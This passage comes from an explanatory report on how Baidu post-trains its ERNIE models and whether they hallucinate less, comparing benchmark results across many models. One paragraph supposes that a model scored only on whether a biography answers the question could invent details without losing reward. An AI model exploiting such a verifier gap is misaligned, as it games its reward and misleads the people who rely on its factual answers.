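The last row doesn't match the ERNIE Team's description. The team writes that the hints shrink until the model explores entirely by itself, but under the published formula they never shrink for questions with a pass rate of zero, which need hints most. The formula also uses the pass rate from before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't adjust if the model improves faster or slower than expected. Baidu may have handled such cases in its code, but the report doesn't mention them.

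### ERNIE 5.1: several teachers and one student

Training one model on many skills has a drawback that Baidu calls the seesaw effect, in which getting better at one skill makes the model worse at another. Baidu had already combined reinforcement learning with self-distillation in ERNIE X1.1, a reasoning model from September 2025, according to a company release carried by Stockwatch (2025). For ERNIE 5.1, which came out in May 2026, it used a pipeline with four stages. The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* describes them:

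1. SFT on a broad set of chats, code, maths and tool use.
2. Separate training of expert models for code, reasoning and agent tasks.
3. Distillation, in which a single student model learns from all the experts.
4. General reinforcement learning on open-ended conversation and creative tasks.

Baidu trains each expert separately with its own reward signals, so a reward for concise reasoning can't make the coding expert worse. i-SCOOP's *Ernie 5.1 from Baidu cuts compute costs while chasing top AI models* notes that agent training often relies on checks such as whether code runs or a spreadsheet action is valid.

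In the third stage, the student writes its own answers and compares its probability for each token with the experts' probabilities. It therefore gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes. In ordinary SFT, by contrast, a model only sees good answers and gets no practice in recovering from a bad start. The difference that the student learns to reduce is the reverse KL divergence:

D = Σ p_student · log(p_student / p_teacher)

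The sum covers all possible next tokens. Reverse KL strongly discourages the student from choosing tokens to which the teacher gives very low probability, but it adds only a small penalty when the student drops good alternatives. Suppose the teacher gives two good openings for a story a probability of 0.5 each. If the student uses one of them 99% of the time, the divergence is only 0.64, and dropping the other opening entirely raises it only to 0.69. With the student and teacher swapped in the formula, the divergence would be 1.61 in the first case and infinite in the second.

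According to The Decoder, Baidu says that distillation tends to make answers too polished and too similar. This probably helps explain why the fourth stage is necessary. Its reinforcement learning on conversation and creative writing is meant to restore some variety. Variety is useful in fiction but can reduce accuracy, since there are usually many more ways to get a fact wrong than to get it right.

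Baidu also rebuilt its training system so that generating answers, scoring them and updating the model now run as separate processes, and one slow step doesn't hold up the others. CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1* (2026) calls the reinforcement learning "fully asynchronous". The Decoder reported that a correction for mixture-of-experts models halved the numerical drift between the programs for training and generation, a problem Baidu also had to deal with in ERNIE 5.0.

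At least one other developer also combines expert teachers with one student. *MiniCPM5-1B*, the model card of a much smaller model, lists reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own answers. The developer also published a version of the model from before these stages, so outsiders can measure their combined effect, which they can't do for ERNIE 5.1 because Baidu has kept its weights private.

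### A slow model that judges a fast one

On 12 November 2026, Baidu presented 文心闪电 ("Ernie Lightning"), a model it had first developed for its search engine. Search users expect an answer almost at once, which leaves little time for checking. Baidu's solution is a scheme it calls Looping. A fast model answers users, while a slower model that reasons for longer acts as a judge and continually provides feedback to improve the fast one, according to 赵广立's *百度发布两款应用模型* (2026), a report in the newspaper 中国科学报.

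Suppose someone asks when a museum closes on public holidays, and the fast model gives the normal closing time. A slow model judging the answer could find the mistake by rereading the search results, and its verdict could help the fast model with similar questions later, but the first user would still have received the wrong time. The slow model is also only useful if it catches mistakes that the fast model misses. If both models learned the same false claim in pre-training, the slow model may approve it unless it checks a source.

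The newspaper doesn't report whether the feedback serves as a reward, as new training examples or in some other way. The figures Baidu released with the model measure cost and speed, not whether the judge made the answers more accurate. For example, 凤凰网科技's *百度发布文心闪电与文心一镜两款模型* (2026) reports Baidu's claim that the system that runs the model costs at least 30% less.

### What survives a model upgrade

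At the same event, Robin Li described an earlier mistake. When large language models were new, Baidu's engineers were keen to fine-tune open-source models for their own products. The results were good for a while but soon fell behind when new models came out. Baidu then stopped its business departments from training models and left the work to a central team, according to 第一财经's *李彦宏：AI变革时代百度踩过这些坑* (2026).

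Fine-tuning adjusts one model's weights, and those adjustments don't transfer to a successor with different weights. The example answers remain usable, but Baidu has to pay for the training again, and the new model may already do better without it than the old model did with it. A document database for retrieval doesn't have this problem, and a verifier that runs code or compares numbers can score the next model's answers unchanged. Human comparisons become outdated sooner, because a better model writes answers unlike the ones people compared. This is a practical reason to prefer verifiers, though Li didn't make that argument.

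Upgrades also make it hard to tell which training method helped, because the pre-trained model usually changes at the same time. Outsiders can avoid this problem by using ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, a purely pre-trained model that Baidu recommends as a "clean research baseline". A research group could train one copy with DPO and another with a verifier, using the same questions, and then count each copy's false statements. Any difference would come from the added training, and repeated runs would show how much of it was due to chance.

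Since Baidu also opened the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, researchers can compare the base model with Baidu's post-trained version. That would measure the combined effect of everything Baidu did between the two, but not the effect of any single method. ifanr's *百度正式开源文心 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reports that the Preview weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify them. But the model has 280 billion parameters, of which it uses 14 billion for each token, so training it repeatedly would be too expensive for many university groups.

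Baidu has said little about the Preview's post-training. 钛媒体's *实测百度文心5.5 Flash Preview* mentions a training environment for making videos that covers every step from script to dubbing. When developing a game, the model turns visual problems into measurable tests of the code, so it can check its work even though it can only read text. Neither detail is about factual accuracy.

### How much human feedback remains?

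The post-training chapter of the ERNIE 5.0 report describes verifiers but doesn't mention human preference data or describe separate training against harmful answers. Baidu may well have used both, since companies often keep such work private and Chinese rules make providers of public chatbots responsible for what their models generate.

People can also influence the rewards without choosing between answers. Someone has to select the SFT examples, write or check the reference answers, and decide what a model judge should look for. The judge may also have learned from human comparisons. It is also unclear from the ERNIE 4.5 model card whether annotators ranked the answers in the model's preference pairs or Baidu paired correct and incorrect answers automatically.

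Human preferences are hardest to replace in tasks without a right answer, such as writing a letter of condolence. The last stage of ERNIE 5.1's training consists of tasks like this, but The Decoder doesn't report who or what scores the responses. A language model can act as the judge, but *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research found a gap between how well such judges do on benchmarks and how much they help in reinforcement learning.

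Factual writing is somewhere in between. A verifier can easily check a single date if it has the correct one. A biography may contain fifty claims, and the verifier would have to separate them, find a source for each and check whether that source supports the claim. If it only checked whether the biography answered the question, the model could invent details without losing any reward. Baidu hasn't published enough about its verifiers to show how they treat long factual answers.

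## Have these methods made ERNIE hallucinate less?

The clearest evidence is for retrieval. In an independent 2023 test in Chinese, Ernie Bot and three other chatbots with search made far fewer factual errors than most models without it. By Baidu's own measurements, ERNIE 5.0 recalls an unusually large number of facts. But a model that recalls many facts can still invent an answer when it can't recall one, and it is much less clear how often current ERNIE models do that.

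### What Baidu has claimed

Baidu's claims have become more specific over time:

- March 2023: Baidu promised "accurate" responses at Ernie Bot's launch.
- October 2024: Robin Li said of chatbots' accuracy that the "problem has pretty much been solved", according to International Finance.
- November 2024: Baidu introduced iRAG, which bases generated images on real photographs. Li said that for models handling several media "the hallucination issue remains unresolved", as reported in KrASIA's *Baidu is all-in on AI, but Sora-style advances remain premature*.
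- 9 September 2025: "Compared to ERNIE X1, ERNIE X1.1's factuality is up 34.8%", Baidu (2025) announced.
- February 2026: Post-training "effectively enhances factual recall and answer calibration", the ERNIE Team wrote in the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*.

Li's two statements from 2024 can both be true, since the October one was about text. In that statement, Li was describing chatbots built on any frontier model, not ERNIE specifically, and said their accuracy was the biggest change of the previous 18 to 20 months. Baidu was less optimistic when it announced iRAG a few weeks later, calling hallucinations "one of the most intractable barriers", according to Kalkine Media's *Baidu Unveils iRAG and No-Code Tool Miaoda to Drive AI Application Boom*.

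### What does "up 34.8%" mean?

Baidu's release doesn't name the test behind the X1.1 figure or give X1's score on it, so the claim can be read in at least three ways. The table shows what X1.1 would have scored under each, assuming that the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly and that every other answer is wrong.

| X1's score | If the score rose by 34.8% | If it rose by 34.8 points | If wrong answers fell by 34.8% |
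|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.0 | 54.8 | 47.8 |
| 50 | 67.4 | 84.8 | 67.4 |
| 70 | 94.4 | Impossible | 80.4 |

The second column is the most natural reading of "up 34.8%". Even then, X1.1 could be wrong about most questions or very few, depending on X1's score. Baidu reported smaller gains for instruction following (12.5%) and agent tasks (9.6%), perhaps because it worked hardest on factuality or because X1 was weakest there.

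Deep News' *Baidu Unveils Upgraded Wenxin Large Model X1.1* (2025) reports that Haifeng Wang credited the gain to reinforcement learning based on "knowledge consistency verification". The phrase suggests a verifier that compares the model's statements with known facts, which would be a promising way to reduce hallucination. This is the only case here where Baidu linked a factuality figure to a particular training method. But if Baidu's test used a similar check, X1.1 had in effect been trained for the test, and the gain on other questions may have been smaller.

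### Why accuracy is not a hallucination rate

The ERNIE 5.0 results are easier to interpret because Baidu named the tests. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, each with a single correct answer, and ChineseSimpleQA uses the same format in Chinese. In the standard version of both tests, a language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

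| Model | SimpleQA | ChineseSimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 | 74.01 | 86.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.33 | 84.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.00 | 76.50 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 51.30 | 75.10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 28.02 | 72.37 |

These scores are Baidu's best evidence that ERNIE has become more accurate. ERNIE 5.0 came first on both tests and beat GPT-5 by almost 23 points on SimpleQA. However, Baidu ran the comparison with its own internal software, and the four rivals all date from 2025. Baidu doesn't say in its discussion of the results whether the models could search the web. They probably couldn't, because the rivals' SimpleQA scores would be surprisingly low with web search.

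The scores are presumably the percentage of answers marked correct. If so, a wrong answer counts the same as "I don't know", and two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they mislead people. Suppose two models each answer 74 of 100 questions correctly. Model A declines 20 of the rest and gets 6 wrong, while model B never declines and gets 26 wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
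|---|---|---|
| Correct answers as a share of all questions | 74% | 74% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 7.5% | 26% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 23% | 100% |
| Correct answers minus wrong ones | 68 | 48 |

The last two rows are measures from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics by Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models. The company calls the third row the hallucination rate. The fourth row is the test's main index, which adds a point for each correct answer, deducts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so declining scores better on average whenever p is below 0.5.

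Gemini 3 Pro, the runner-up in Baidu's comparison, shows that the difference is large in practice. A preview version answered 54% of the Omniscience questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 88%, so it rarely declined to answer when it didn't know. ERNIE 5.0 might do better or worse, and we can't tell which from its SimpleQA score. Artificial Analysis also lists a preview of ERNIE 5.0 from November 2025, but the written summary in its *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* doesn't include a hallucination rate.

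### Did post-training make ERNIE more truthful?

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* says that post-training improved recall and calibration, but this fits poorly with its own tables. ChineseSimpleQA is the only knowledge test for which the report gives scores for both the base model and the finished one, and the score fell from 90.09 to 86.03. The report gives no base score for SimpleQA. Later in the same chapter, it says the model's factual strengths were "almost retained" after post-training, which is closer to the reported results.

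The fall may not mean that ERNIE 5.0 became less truthful. The base model saw ten worked examples before each question, and the test settings for the finished model may have differed. Examples show a base model what kind of answer to give, and if none of them is a refusal, they also encourage it to answer everything. A finished model may decline more often. If the base model got 10 of 100 questions wrong, while ERNIE 5.0 got 6 wrong and declined 8, post-training would have lowered both accuracy and hallucination. If ERNIE 5.0 never declined, it made about 14 errors, compared with the base model's 10. Either is possible, because the tables don't include the number of declined questions.

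Calibration, which is different from both accuracy and hallucination rate, is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model that is 95% confident about every SimpleQA question and gets 74% of them right is badly overconfident, even though 74% is a high score. Measuring calibration requires a confidence level for each answer, which Baidu's results don't include.

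The evidence that post-training helped is better for images. On SimpleVQA, a set of factual questions about pictures, ERNIE 5.0 scored 61.54 before post-training and 67.64 after. But on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model answers from the picture or from what it expects to see, the finished model scored 63.87, below GPT-5 at 66.58 and Gemini 3 Pro at 73.48. The problem Li described as unresolved in 2024 therefore remained in early 2026, for other developers as well as Baidu.

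Other Chinese models have also lost factual accuracy after pre-training. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models*, collected 450 questions designed to make models hallucinate. Of these, 206 test knowledge. The other 244 are misleading, such as "What kind of tree is on the moon?", which can lead a model to repeat a Chinese legend as fact. The researchers tested seven models before and after chat training. Baichuan2-13B answered 46% of the knowledge questions without hallucinating before the training and 32% after it, but improved from 23% to 62% on the easier misleading questions. Four other models showed the same pattern, while two Qwen models improved on both kinds of question.

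These results suggest that SFT and RLHF are good at teaching a model to spot a false premise but don't reliably make it more accurate about obscure facts. But the loss of accuracy may be smaller than it looks, because Cheng and colleagues counted a refusal as a hallucination unless the question had no answer. A chat model that had learned to admit ignorance would therefore have scored worse.

### How ERNIE compared with other models in 2025

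Jiang, Lu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) tested how well 37 Chinese and American models avoid hallucination in Chinese (*Beware AI's Tall Tales*). They gave separate scores for factual hallucinations, which contradict the real world, and faithful hallucinations, which contradict the user's instructions or a text in the prompt. One prompt in the factual test complains about an iPhone the user supposedly owned in 2000, seven years before the first one went on sale. The results below come from HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, and higher scores are better.

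| Model | Rank | Factual | Faithful | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 1 | 72 | 100 | 86 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 7 | 57 | 88 | 73 |
| ERNIE X1-Turbo | 14 (tied) | 47 | 84 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 (tied) | 52 | 68 | 60 |
| ERNIE 4.5-Turbo | 30 (tied) | 31 | 72 | 51 |

ERNIE was behind the leaders here. ByteDance's Doubao, the best Chinese model, scored 10 points more than X1-Turbo on factual questions and 26 more than ERNIE 4.5-Turbo. Only three of the 37 models scored lower on these questions than ERNIE 4.5-Turbo. By then Baidu had been promoting knowledge enhancement for more than two years, so the technique hadn't given its standard model an advantage in Chinese.

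More encouragingly for Baidu, X1-Turbo, which reasons before it answers, did better than the other ERNIE model on both kinds of hallucination. This fits the idea that Baidu's reinforcement learning for reasoning also made answers more reliable. But reasoning doesn't always reduce hallucination. In thinking mode, Claude 4 Opus's score on factual questions rose from 64 to 73, while Grok 3's fell from 36 to 29. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 12 points lower on faithfulness than its standard model.

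The faithfulness score covers more than hallucination in the usual sense. Some of its tasks test whether a model can follow a formal instruction, such as using the word "trees" exactly three times, and a model can fail these without stating anything false.

HKU published the results on 9 September 2025, the day Baidu announced X1.1, so they don't include that model or the later ERNIE 5.0. Baidu reported a 34.8% improvement from X1 to X1.1 on an unnamed test. If X1.1 improved on X1-Turbo by the same percentage on HKU's factual questions, it would score about 63, above every other Chinese model tested but well below GPT-5. This estimate only gives a sense of scale, because the baseline is different and the test may be too.

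### Did retrieval make Ernie Bot more accurate?

Ernie Bot did best of the 24 models that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2023, with 69.33% of its answers free of hallucination. GPT-4, which had no search tool in this test, reached 53.11%. Ernie Bot's lead came entirely from the knowledge questions, where it got 76% right and GPT-4 got 32%. GPT-4 did better on the misleading questions, scoring 58% on the 69 hardest, compared with 46% for Ernie Bot. A search engine is little help with a question like whether to wish someone a life of a hundred years on their hundredth birthday.

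The same difference appears across the whole test. On the knowledge questions, the four chatbots with retrieval averaged 75%, and the twelve without it averaged 27%. This difference is far larger than the five points search added in Baidu's own PLATO-K experiment.

Part of the gap probably comes from the design of the test. The researchers kept only knowledge questions that both ChatGPT and a Chinese chat model usually got wrong, which favours facts that a search engine can find but models often get wrong without one. The chatbots with search also differed from the others in size and training, and nobody tested Ernie Bot with its search switched off. Still, a gap of almost 50 points is hard to explain without a substantial benefit from retrieval.

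The result doesn't show that Baidu's version of retrieval was better than its competitors'. Baichuan2-53B gave only five fewer correct answers than Ernie Bot and beat it on the knowledge questions, scoring 84%. GPT-4 graded the answers and agreed with human judges about 93% of the time, so grading errors could account for a difference of five answers.

Retrieval also only helps if the model stays faithful to the text it retrieves. The software company Vectara tests this by having models summarise 1,000 short documents and using another model to detect statements that the documents don't support. Its *Hallucination Leaderboard* for August 2025 covers more than 100 models but none from Baidu. The results show that a model's skill at reasoning or recalling facts doesn't reliably indicate how faithful it is. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9%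 for the company's standard model, DeepSeek-V3.

Baidu's closest test of ERNIE 5.0 with search is BrowseComp-zh, in which a model must find obscure facts on the Chinese web. ERNIE 5.0 scored 64.71, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking (65.00) and Gemini 3 Pro (63.67). A wrong final answer can come from a failed search or a misread page, and the score doesn't separate the two.

### What fourth place on Search Arena means

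ERNIE 5.1 ranked fourth on Search Arena in May 2026 with a score of 1,223, behind two versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 Search, according to Codersera's *Baidu ERNIE 5.1*. Search Arena is a public website where users ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models with access to web search, and vote for the better one.

The site turns the votes into ratings much as a reward model learns from human comparisons. On the scale that such rankings normally use, ERNIE 5.1 would win about 57% of the votes against a model rated 50 points lower, at 1,173. When neighbouring models in the ranking have only slightly different ratings, users have almost no preference between them.

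For Baidu, this is a good result in a realistic setting. Users choose their own questions, and the ranking tests the whole system, including the search engine, rather than the model's memory alone. It also covers a much newer model than the Hong Kong study. But the votes measure which answer people prefer, and accuracy is only one reason to prefer an answer. Some users will check the sources, while others will choose the answer that is clearer or has more links.
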